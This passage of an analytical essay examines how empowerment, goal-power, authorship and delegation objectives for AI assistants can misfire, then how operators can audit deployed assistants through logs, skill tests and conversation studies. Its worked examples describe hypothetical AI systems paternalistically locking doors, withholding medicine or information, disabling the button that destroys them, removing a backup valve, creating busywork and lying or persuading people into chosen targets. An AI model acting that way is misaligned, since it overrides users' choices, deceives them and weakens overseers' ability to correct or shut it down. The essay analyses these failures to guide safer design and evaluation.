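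This test adds a fifth room to the four-room example. No boxes block any of the doors. For ten steps, the person can move to any of the four ordinary rooms in a single step, but the fifth room's door locks behind anyone who enters and stays locked until the ten steps are over. The person knows this and wants to go in anyway, perhaps for a silent retreat. The assistant can lock that door before the person enters or leave it alone.

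| | Ability at the first step | At each of the nine later steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door locked | 2 bits | 2 bits | 20 bits |
| Door open, person goes in | 2.32 bits | 0 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Door open, person stays out | 2.32 bits | 2.32 bits | 23.2 bits |

Empowerment and undiscounted goal power give the same figures here. An assistant that maximises either total locks the door if it knows that the person wants to go in. It leaves the door open only if it thinks the person is less than about 15% likely to use it. Heitzig and Potham's full formula, which gives extra weight to periods of low power, lowers this limit to about 7% when its exponents for time, people and uncertainty are set to 1. If the designer chose the objective for people's benefit, locking the door meets all three of Dworkin's conditions for paternalism.

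With an autonomy-preservation objective, the result depends on the baseline. If the baseline is the starting state, the penalty for locking the door is 0.32 bits per step, or 3.2 in total, and the penalty for letting the person in is 20.9, so the assistant still locks it. If the baseline is inaction, there is no penalty for leaving the door alone, because the person would have gone in anyway. Locking it carries a penalty of 0.32 bits at the first step, so the assistant leaves it open.

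A human-authorship objective with an open target gives the assistant no reason to lock the door, since the person walks in unaided. The delegation objective forbids locking it, because nobody assigned that task to the assistant. But it also requires that people be able to take tasks back at every step, and someone in the fifth room can't take over a task outside it. This gives the assistant a reason to keep people out, so the designer should apply the requirement only when the AI causes the loss of that ability.

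A designer could keep the ability objective and change how the assistant adds up the scores. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that their comparisons score a single state, whereas a deployed objective would add up scores over all the states visited, which can change the result. An assistant that scored only the first step would leave the door open, because 2.32 is more than 2. One that discounted later steps would leave it open only if each step counted for less than about 14% of the one before. With such a steep discount, the assistant would also ignore future harms that the person very much wants to avoid.

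Weighting the goals by how likely the person is to have them works better. If, based on the records, there is a 90% chance that the person wants the fifth room, locking the door scores −33 bits and leaving it open scores about −1.2, so the assistant leaves it open. If the chance is only 10%, locking it scores −1.5 and leaving it open scores −3.0, so the assistant locks it. The assistant would therefore still lock the door when someone has unusual wishes.

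A similar failure has occurred in a simulation. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) trained an assistant to increase the variety of states that another agent, the leader, could reach. The assistant didn't know what the leader wanted. In one grid, the leader's reward was an apple in a dead end, where there are few places to go. The assistant blocked the way to the apple when its planning horizon was short, but moved aside when the horizon was longer. The longer horizon probably helped because the leader could walk back out, which it couldn't do in a one-way room.

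### The argument from long horizons

Jacob Cannell's *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022) made an ambitious case for the ability objective. Cannell argued that because nearly all long-term aims require the same means, such as health, wealth and knowledge, a safe AI doesn't need a detailed model of human values and "simply needs to empower us". He claimed that as the discount factor approaches 1, the best plan for empowerment approaches the best plan for a wide range of values.

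In the comments on the post, Charlie Steiner objected that such an AI would oppose him doing anything with his power, because he might use it up. It would prefer to persuade or rewrite him into wanting power as an end in itself. Cannell replied that the AI would have no incentive to change anyone's long-term goals, though it might have an incentive to make people more patient. He agreed that the objective favours saving power over using it, and suggested that a designer could match the AI's discount rate to the person's, or use a learned model of what people want in the short term and leave only the long term to empowerment. He acknowledged that the first remedy weakens his argument if taken far, because the two plans converge only when the distant future counts for nearly as much as the present.

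Cannell also thought that most apparent spending converts one kind of power into another. An evening out with friends turns money into social ties, and a submarine trip gives people a story to tell. He accepted that some spending, such as buying an expensive meal to eat alone at home, is purely for pleasure.

Even if he is right about most spending, the convergence argument explains how people prepare for what they want, but not when they should stop preparing. Suppose someone's savings grow by 3% a year. Waiting another year always makes them richer, so an AI that maximises their ability to act in the distant future never has a reason to recommend spending the money. A commenter made the related point that if a cut-off date is too far away, the AI hoards, and if it is too near, the AI behaves like Du and colleagues' copilot, which hovered instead of landing. Cannell replied that the game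 was too short to be a fair test, and that with limited fuel and years of life after landing, the best plan for empowerment would be to land safely. That answers the copilot case, because landing leads to more options later, but it doesn't answer the case of the one-way room, because entering the room never does.

The commenters' hardest case was suicide. JenniferRM asked what the AI would do if someone decided, after 500 years of climbing mountains and proving theorems, that they no longer wanted to live. Cannell answered that an AI serving only that person would oppose this, while one serving all of humanity might accept some suicides because they would hardly lower the total. He later argued that a good objective should pass the test of preventing suicide. In his example, a cosmic ray gives a happy man, Bob, a benign tumour that makes him suicidal. Bob would have wanted the AI to prevent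 this, and would probably still accept a cure.

The example is persuasive because Bob's wish has a cause he would be glad to lose. It doesn't settle the case of a dying patient who has thought about the decision for years and refused every alternative. Another commenter pointed out that euthanasia is legal in several countries and thought it could be the moral choice. A third argued that the objective has failed if people have to overpower the AI or negotiate with it to get something they might validly want.

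Addiction is a better case for the ability objective. An addictive drug can take away someone's health, money and job, so an AI that keeps it from them may increase their ability over a lifetime. The same reasoning supports an AI fencing off the stairs from a small child, acting on its own understanding of the danger instead of the child's. Few people object to that for children, but doing the same to a competent adult without their consent is paternalism. An adult who asked in advance to be kept away from the drug has given some consent, although they may object later. The measure of ability doesn't account for these differences. It can give the same low score to someone with an addiction and someone on a silent retreat, because both have few options.

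### What a goal-power robot withholds

Goal power accounts for human error, which gives the robot further reasons to restrict people. Heitzig and Potham derive some of these behaviours mathematically and predict others without proof. The last column of the table assumes that the person has not agreed to the behaviour and the designer chose the objective for people's own good.

| Behaviour | Support | Paternalistic? |
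|---|---|---|
| Offers a limited menu | Proof for a single choice | Yes, if the person can't get the other items elsewhere |
| Asks for confirmation | Proof for a robot that ignores future power | Usually not, because the person still decides |
| Withholds the means of self-harm | Expectation | Yes |
| Withholds the means of harming others | Expectation | No, because it protects someone else |
| Disables the button that destroys it | Proof in a small model | Yes, if the person wants to be able to press it |
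| Gives people false beliefs about one another | Expectation | Yes, if it does this for the good of the people it deceives |

If the robot stops the menu at 19 items, somebody who wanted the twentieth, and would have found it easily, can't have it. The limit looks harmless because a long menu leads to mistakes. A button that shows the full list would remove most of the interference.

Confirming commands takes the person time. At the 10% error rate considered earlier, the 2026 formula gives one confirmation, so the person has to give each command twice. (Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper has the robot ask for confirmation twice in a similar model.) The formula gives two confirmations at an error rate of 20% and none at 49%, where the person's confirmations are hardly more reliable than a coin toss.

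Heitzig and Potham give another reason for asking. A person about to do something irreversible keeps the power to decide for as long as the robot delays. They add that the robot will eventually obey, because otherwise the person could never attain the goal. But they prove this only for a robot that gives no weight to people's future power. In the one-way room, a robot that does give it weight may have a reason never to obey.

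The same problem arises with dangerous things, such as strong medicine. Heitzig and Potham expect the robot to provide them only if it predicts that the person will most probably not use them for self-harm. The robot thus freely offers an option to people who are unlikely to take it, as with the 15% limit for the one-way room. As a general rule for adults, this makes a person's freedom depend on a prediction about how they will use it, though the same rule may be good policy for a pharmacy.

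The destroy button is similar, because the robot enables it only if it thinks a press is very unlikely. The robot is more tolerant of the pause button, but perhaps less than Heitzig and Potham suggest. In their numerical example, the robot's help adds 10 bits to a person's power, and it allows pausing if the chance of a pause at each step is below about 1 in 11. But their proof raises the number of bits to a power, while the objective they define raises 2 to a power proportional to the number of bits. With the objective as defined and its exponents set to 1, the chance must be below about 1 in 1,000, or about 1 in 3 if the robot adds only 2 bits.

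A robot could sometimes help people by giving them false beliefs. If everyone cheats because they expect others to, a robot that convinced them otherwise could leave everyone better able to reach their goals. Heitzig and Potham suggest discouraging such deception by penalising the gap between what people believe about others' behaviour and what the robot's model predicts. That penalty wouldn't cover lies about other things, such as what is behind a door.

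### Removing the backup

Under an authorship objective, the AI can score higher by making help less available. Suppose a person must close a valve before a tank overflows and succeeds 80% of the time. A backup valve is set to close at the same moment and works 95% of the time, independently of the person. The tank is safe unless both fail, so the chance of success is 1 − 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.99. If both valves close, either would have been enough, so the person's degree of responsibility is 1/2.

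| | Chance of success | Person's degree of responsibility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the backup | 0.99 | 1/2 | 0.495 |
| Without the backup | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 |

An AI that maximises the product disconnects the backup, and the tank then overflows 20 times as often. The table uses a degree of 1/2 throughout, but the person's degree is 1 if only their valve closes and 0 if only the backup does. Multiplying within each case gives 0.8 × (0.95 × 1/2 + 0.05 × 1) = 0.42 with the backup, so the AI has even more reason to remove it. Instead requiring a degree of at least 1/2 gives 0.80 with or without the backup, while any higher threshold favours removing it.

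A designer can fix this by having the backup close only after the person has failed. The person then has a degree of 1 whenever they succeed, as Suzy does when her rock reaches the bottle first. The score is 0.80 with or without the backup, so even a small extra reward for success makes the AI keep it. The fix works only if the causal model has a separate variable for whether the backup closed, and only for tasks that leave time for a second attempt.

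Advice is harder to protect because it must come before the person acts. In Douer and Meyer's factory experiment, switching off the warning light would have raised the inspectors' share of the uncertainty to 1, but the weaker inspectors would have missed more defects. An AI rewarded for that share has an incentive to withhold information. Whether this is paternalistic depends on why the designer wants people to decide unaided, but the inspectors lose useful information either way.

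The AI could also create work. Suppose it earns a point for every outcome that people bring about, such as a cleared doorway. It can put a lightweight box in each of ten doorways every night and earn ten points when people move them in the morning. Like the authorities who ordered Natasha to go out, it is making people act. An open target prevents this if the designer applies it to every outcome that the AI affects, because the blocked doorways are also outcomes and the AI caused them. Rewarding the *share* of outcomes that people bring about, instead of the number, is weaker protection, because the AI could still raise that share by adding enough small tasks for people to do.

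### Talking people into the target

When the target is fixed, the AI can meet it by changing what the person wants to do and leaving all the action to them. Suppose the target is that the person walks to room B, and they are equally likely to want any of the four rooms. An AI that clears the doors and says nothing succeeds 25% of the time. If it falsely tells the person that the other three rooms are flooded, it succeeds nearly every time. The person still takes every step and would have ended up elsewhere if they had walked elsewhere, so their share of the steps and their degree of responsibility are both 1.

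The share of uncertainty could reveal the manipulation, but only if the AI's lies vary. Suppose the AI picks a room at random each time and says that the others are flooded. Its message then predicts where the person goes, so the person's share is 0. If the AI always steers people to room B, the outcome has no uncertainty, so the share is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

When the AI's words change a person's choice, a good test of whether to give the person credit for it is whether they would still make the same choice after learning what the AI had said and why. Someone warned that the other rooms are flooded would do so if the warning was true, but not if it was false. This test is better than giving no credit for any choice the AI's words changed, because that rule would also exclude choices changed by truthful warnings, which the person is glad to have. However, the test takes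 a lot of work to run, and the AI must not give the explanation itself.

An open target removes the reason for this kind of lie. Letting the person choose the target should do the same, but only if the choice is final before the AI's reward depends on it. Otherwise the AI gains by talking people into easy targets. For example, if the AI persuades someone who wants to write a novel to write a short poem instead, they are more likely to finish and will still have written every word themselves.

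### Consent that the AI can influence

One commenter on Cannell's post proposed that an empowering AI should offer help and wait for permission before acting on people. This seems to avoid paternalism, since an act is paternalistic under Dworkin's definition only if the person has not consented to it. The delegation objective relies on consent in the same way.

However, the AI may be able to influence the answer. In the one-way room example, a consent rule would let the assistant lock the door only if the person agrees. If 10% of the people who want to go in agree when asked neutrally, the assistant's expected total is 4.1 bits. If persuasion raises that to 60%, it is 12.9 bits. The rule stops the assistant from locking people out by force, but the assistant still scores higher by talking them out of going in. Cannell himself thought that an early AI might find it easy to use "some clever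 words" to steer people towards greater future empowerment.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, helps explain how such agreement can be flawed. In one example, someone is making a decision about a forest. An assistant might lead them to believe that the area is degraded scrubland, or pressure them, without their noticing, into believing that economic needs come first. They might also value the forest but be short of time, and let the assistant write their public comment. In each case, the person could sincerely agree to what the assistant does. The study concludes that an AI that substitutes its own value judgements for the user's risks disempowering them, however good its intentions.

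Consent produced in this way doesn't remove the paternalism. If an assistant misleads someone for their own good into agreeing to a locked door, the deception is itself an interference they never consented to. The assistant may still persuade them honestly. It may tell them that the fifth door won't open for ten steps, and even that it thinks going in is a mistake, as long as they can also hear the case for going in.

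Consent is therefore not enough while the AI gains from a particular answer. The designer can remove the gain by giving the AI the same score whether the person says yes or no, but then the AI has no reason to explain the choice well. Someone with no stake in the answer could explain it instead. When a choice is reversible, such as who does the driving, people can correct many mistakes by withdrawing consent. Withdrawing consent can't help someone the AI has talked into the one-way room, so for irreversible choices the independent explanation has to come before the person consents.

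## Checking an assistant already in use

Every score so far depends on a model of the person and the assistant, and the model may be wrong. Once people are using an assistant, its operator can collect evidence on whether they remain able to do things and whether they still do them.

### Success rates in the logs

Logs are the cheapest evidence, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive a check that needs only two numbers from them. Divide the log into episodes, each short enough for the person to have a single goal. P is the share of episodes in which the person attained that goal. K is the average number of goals on the list that came true in an episode, whether or not the person wanted them. With N equally likely goals, K/N is how often an episode would satisfy a goal picked at random. The *satisfaction floor* is

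d(P ‖ K/N) = P log₂ [P / (K/N)] + (1 − P) log₂ [(1 − P) / (1 − K/N)].

Goal revelation is the information that an episode carries about the person's goal. It is at least the distance, in bits, between the real success rate and the chance rate.

Suppose people using an assistant in the four-room example reach the room they want on 90% of journeys, and every journey ends in exactly one room. The chance rate is then 1/4, and the floor is 0.9 × log₂ 3.6 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.133, or about 1.37 bits out of a possible 2. With 1,000 independent journeys in the log, the margin of error is about 0.09 bits either way. Other logs would give other floors:

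| Success rate | Goals met per episode | Chance rate | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 25% | 2 bits |
| 90% | 1 | 25% | 1.37 bits |
| 90% | 2 | 50% | 0.53 bits |
| 25% | 1 | 25% | 0 bits |
| 0% | 1 | 25% | 0.42 bits |

The last row shows the miswired assistant, which always takes people to the wrong room. Its floor is above zero because a success rate of zero also differs from chance. The operator has to check that the success rate is above the chance rate before treating a high floor as a good sign.

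Unlike the floor based on goal power, this one allows goals to overlap and doesn't require anyone to work out what would have happened if people had wanted something else. But the log must record which goal the person was pursuing, which is easy to get wrong. Someone who has learned that the assistant never finds room C may stop asking for it and settle for B, which is then logged as a success.

### When the AI predicts well

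The guessing assistant would also score 1.37 bits. Over many journeys on which people want each room equally often, it guesses right 90% of the time and each journey ends in one room. Yet its passengers do nothing and have no empowerment. This seems to contradict the chain of inequalities, in which goal revelation never exceeds empowerment.

The theorem behind the satisfaction floor holds no matter who acts. Its proof compares the success rate for people's real goals with the rate for goals drawn at random, and it assumes only that all goals are equally likely. The 1.37 bits are therefore a correct minimum for goal revelation, because the room where the passenger ends up shows which room they probably wanted. A different theorem links goal revelation to human influence. It assumes that the robot has no access to the goal, so the goal can affect events only through what the person does. Old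 records break this assumption because they give the assistant information about the goal that doesn't come through the person's present actions.

Including the records in the state doesn't justify the 90% figure, which comes from pooling journeys with different records. With the records in the state, the theorem applies separately to each set of records, with all four goals equally likely. If the records point to room B, the assistant goes to B every time, which is right for one goal in four, so the floor is 0.

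An operator can correct for this by grouping episodes according to what the assistant knew beforehand. Within each group, the operator compares the real success rate with the rate after shuffling people's goals among the episodes. The proof also works for unequal goals if the shuffled rate replaces K/N. With the guessing assistant, every journey in a group ends in the same room, so both rates are 90% and the floor is 0. With the clearing assistant and the same records, the real rate is 100% and the shuffled rate is about 81%, so the floor is 0.30 bits.

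The asking assistant also gets 0.30 bits. The corrected check can show that people's wishes made a difference beyond what the AI already knew, but not who did the work. To show who did the work, the operator has to log who took each step, or enough about the machine's information to calculate the share of uncertainty that the ResQu formula leaves to the person. The correction also fails if the assistant knew something that the operator left out of the grouping, which is likely with an assistant that remembers years of conversation.

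### Tests without the AI

Logs can't show what people could do without the assistant. Fan (2026) points out in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that usage data cover tasks and outputs, but not whether users are becoming better able to do the tasks on their own.

Taking the assistant away tests this directly. In the four-room example, the person still has 2 bits of empowerment after the clearing assistant leaves, but 0 after the asking assistant leaves. Outside the example, a skill is often what people lack after an assistant leaves.

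Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested this on school mathematics, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the work in 2025. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial took place at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023, with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes. It covered four 90-minute sessions. Some students practised without AI, some with ChatGPT, and some with a version that gave hints but not the answer. All of them then took a test on the topic. KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* gives these results, compared with the students who had no AI:

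| Help during practice | Practice problems solved | Test score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Hints only | 127% more | About the same |

An operator who saw only the practice logs would have concluded that both versions were making students better at mathematics. Asking the students wouldn't have helped much, because Knowledge at Wharton reports that those who used AI were too optimistic about how much they had learned. Bastani and colleagues think students used the unrestricted version as a "crutch". The harm largely went away when the AI gave hints and left the last step to the student. Students solved more than twice as many problems with the hints, but their test scores were no better than if they had practised alone.

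Professional programmers can lose out in the same way. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. The library, Trio, helps Python programs do several things at once. According to Anthropic, the company behind the study, the developers who used AI averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, while the others averaged 67%. The gap was widest on questions about debugging.

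The difference was 0.74 standard deviations. With so few participants, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3, so the experiment is better evidence that AI impaired learning than of how much. The AI group finished in about 23 minutes and the other group in about 25, a gap that could easily be due to chance. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* reports in its abstract that participants who handed the coding over completely gained some speed but learned less.

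How developers used the AI seemed to matter. The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds* attributes the better results of some developers, such as those who asked the AI only conceptual questions, to mental effort. It adds that the group without AI ran into more errors specific to Trio, which apparently helped them understand Trio. But the experiment randomized only access to AI, so the developers who asked conceptual questions may already have been better at learning. The Turkish trial is stronger evidence on this point because it compared two versions of the AI.

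These tests measure what people can do, but someone who can solve a problem may still not try. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) measured both performance and persistence in a series of randomised trials with 1,222 people. On tasks that included mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension, people did better at first with AI, but without it they then did worse and were more likely to give up. Liu suggests that people come to expect immediate answers, although the trials give stronger evidence for the drop in persistence than for this explanation. People may stop trying before they lose any ability, so an operator should record how long they try as well as whether they succeed.

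### Does long-run ability require present practice?

The trials suggest that learners end up less able when they are given answers than when they have to find them, and that the harm is smaller when the AI leaves the thinking to them. An objective based on people's ability years from now therefore gives an assistant a reason to leave learners some of the work.

Whether an autonomy-preservation objective gives the same reason depends on its baseline. The developers started without knowing Trio, so those who used AI presumably knew more at the end than at the beginning. They lost nothing compared with the starting state, but they lost 17 percentage points compared with an idle AI. To protect skills that people haven't acquired yet, the objective needs a baseline other than the starting state.

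The trials don't show that people lose skills they already have, because the participants were learning new material over a few hours. Testing for such a loss would take a study of experienced people over years. Fan says that nobody has shown AI to erode skill formation across a whole population, and that existing measurements can't settle whether it does. Fan proposes linking people's usage records, with their consent, to independent tests, while varying whether the AI supplies answers, hints, feedback or evaluation.

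An operator also has to decide which skills to test. *Who's in Charge?*, the study of how people use AI assistants, doesn't count it as disempowerment when someone who has GPS can no longer navigate by the stars, because that skill isn't essential to seeing the world accurately or acting on one's values. The loss of debugging skills is harder to dismiss, because people need them to check what the AI has written. Without them, people may keep accepting programs they can no longer judge, and the logs will keep recording successes until something breaks. The delegation objective has the same weakness, because people's ability to take a task back depends on skills that nobody tests until someone tries to do so.

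A test without AI can also be too strict. The person with a disability who relies on being carried would score zero, and the operator would learn nothing new. A better test for that person is whether they could switch to another assistant or a human helper without losing access to the places they want to go.

A low score without AI also doesn't cancel out what people gain with it. Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, surveyed 331 Microsoft developers about what AI let them do that they couldn't do before. Familiar work done faster came up in 45% of cases, and work previously beyond their reach in 36.9%. These are the developers' own accounts, and the gains depend on having the AI, so someone can report them truthfully and still do badly on a test like Shen and Tamkin's. An operator who publishes only one of the two scores will make the assistant look much better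 or much worse than it is.

### Conversations at scale

Neither logs of success nor tests of skill show whether people are handing over decisions that they would rather have made themselves. Reading conversations can, up to a point. The researchers behind *Who's in Charge?*, most of them from Anthropic or its academic partners, analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. No human read the bulk of them. A small model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical requests, and a larger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe" in three categories. Anthropic gives the rates of severe cases:

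| Category | What a severe case looks like | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the AI | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user leaves many decisions and actions to the AI, in several areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each category. All of these are rates of *potential* disempowerment, because a conversation seldom shows what the person values or does next. They are also approximate, because the model's ratings didn't always match human ones. More than 95% were within one level of the human rating, but the scale has only four levels, and one level separates moderate from severe.

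Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software development. The rating scheme's action category measures substitution only where a person's values are at stake. Help with technical tasks counts as "none", so a person whose AI writes every line of code would not appear in that category, and the low figure for software doesn't show that people still write their own programs.

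The study defines disempowerment by what happens to the user in a situation, so it doesn't primarily measure ability either. Someone who is able to write to their partner can still send a message that doesn't reflect what they feel. The closest thing to a measure of ability is a separate rating for reliance, where the severe level describes someone who can't get through the day without the AI.

A few conversations showed signs that the harm had actually occurred. The rate was 0.048% for reality distortion and 0.018% for action distortion, with no cases found for value judgements. The researchers regard these as minimum figures, since people who regret taking an AI's advice may never come back to say so. In the action cases, users had sent romantic partners or relatives messages that the AI drafted, and some then wrote things like "it wasn't me".

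By most measures of causal responsibility, they were responsible for the message, because they asked for it, they sent it, and it wouldn't have arrived if they hadn't. But they couldn't stand behind what it said, so they lacked something closer to Cao's idea of authorship. An audit that counted only requests and clicks would have found nothing wrong.

### What the ratings reveal

To find out how users felt about such conversations, the researchers examined a second sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. In all three categories, interactions with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was still above average where there were signs that a user had actually adopted false beliefs, but well below average where there were signs of actual value judgement distortion or action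 distortion.

This bears on whether people notice that they are losing control, the point on which Mitelut and colleagues disagree with those who would rely on approval. Users gave poor ratings when they regretted what they had done, but the researchers often identified those cases by the regret itself, so the low ratings are partly a product of the method. The false beliefs are more informative. People who don't know they have been misled have no reason to complain, so approval offers little protection against at least that kind of harm.

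The ratings have limits too. Users choose whether to leave one, each rating covers the whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different reply. The researchers also acknowledge that people may have a lasting wish to defer, which a designer shouldn't simply override.

They also tested a *preference model*, which scores replies during training by how much people are expected to prefer them. On 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, they generated up to 32 replies per prompt and let the preference model pick the best. This didn't change the rate of disempowering replies much. So training with such a model may not cause the problem, but it doesn't reliably correct it.

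The share of rated interactions with moderate or severe potential rose over about a year, most sharply around June 2025. New Claude models came out at about the same time, but the rise took several months. Users may also have become more willing to confide in the AI, or different people may have started leaving ratings. To find out whether a new version is making matters worse, an operator would need to assign versions to users at random.

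### Benchmarks and scoring schemes

Asking every version of an assistant the same benchmark questions can reveal a decline before release. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) covers six behaviours related to human agency, using language models to simulate user requests and evaluate the assistant's answers. The assistants tested gave low to moderate support for agency, and greater capability or better instruction-following didn't consistently raise it. Anthropic's models did best overall, but the separate scores for each behaviour showed that they did worst at avoiding value manipulation.

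No users take part in the benchmark, so its scores measure how an assistant behaves, not what people can do or end up doing. Checking whether the assistant avoids value manipulation is useful because measures of ability and action can miss manipulation, as when an AI talks someone into walking to room B.

Pallikala and Hariprasad (2026), in *EEFA*, propose a scoring scheme for AI agents that includes a score for "Autonomy Preservation". Raters give 0, 1 or 2 points on each of four criteria, and the score is the total divided by the maximum of 8, times 10. The last column is an interpretation in terms of ability and action:

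| Criterion | What the AI should do | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Scope adherence | Keep to the task it was given | Action, because other tasks stay with the person |
| Confirmation seeking | Ask before an irreversible step, such as deleting a file | Action, if the person really considers the question |
| Intervention support | Stop when the person interrupts | Ability to halt the AI |
| Escalation appropriateness | Refer suitable decisions to a human | Action, if the human really decides |

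An assistant could get 10 out of 10 while doing all of someone's work. It would only have to stay within its instructions, get approval before each major step, refer the right decisions to a person and stop when told to. The person might approve steps without reading them and never interrupt. None of the criteria tests whether the person could finish the job after stopping the AI. So despite its name, the score doesn't check whether people's ability stays above a baseline, as an autonomy-preservation objective requires. Pallikala and Hariprasad report no results from applying the scheme, and say it would need revising if raters couldn't apply it consistently.

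Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Combodied Agents*, would instead judge an assistant by what the person "can understand, decide, do, and sustain over time", and call for metrics of agency preservation over long periods. For learning assistants, they propose evaluating growth in capability, retention and independent judgement, which is close to the tests without AI. These are mostly measures of ability. Ding and colleagues don't require people to act for the sake of acting, and they accept almost complete delegation of routine, low-risk, reversible tasks.

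Their opening example is an older person who misses a dose of medicine. An assistant can send another reminder or bring the medicine over, and a benchmark that counts doses taken would reward either. But the person may have forgotten, be confused, have side effects, or have decided not to take it. If they decided not to, missing the dose was their own action, and the benchmark would still count it as a success if the assistant overrode that decision and got them to take it.
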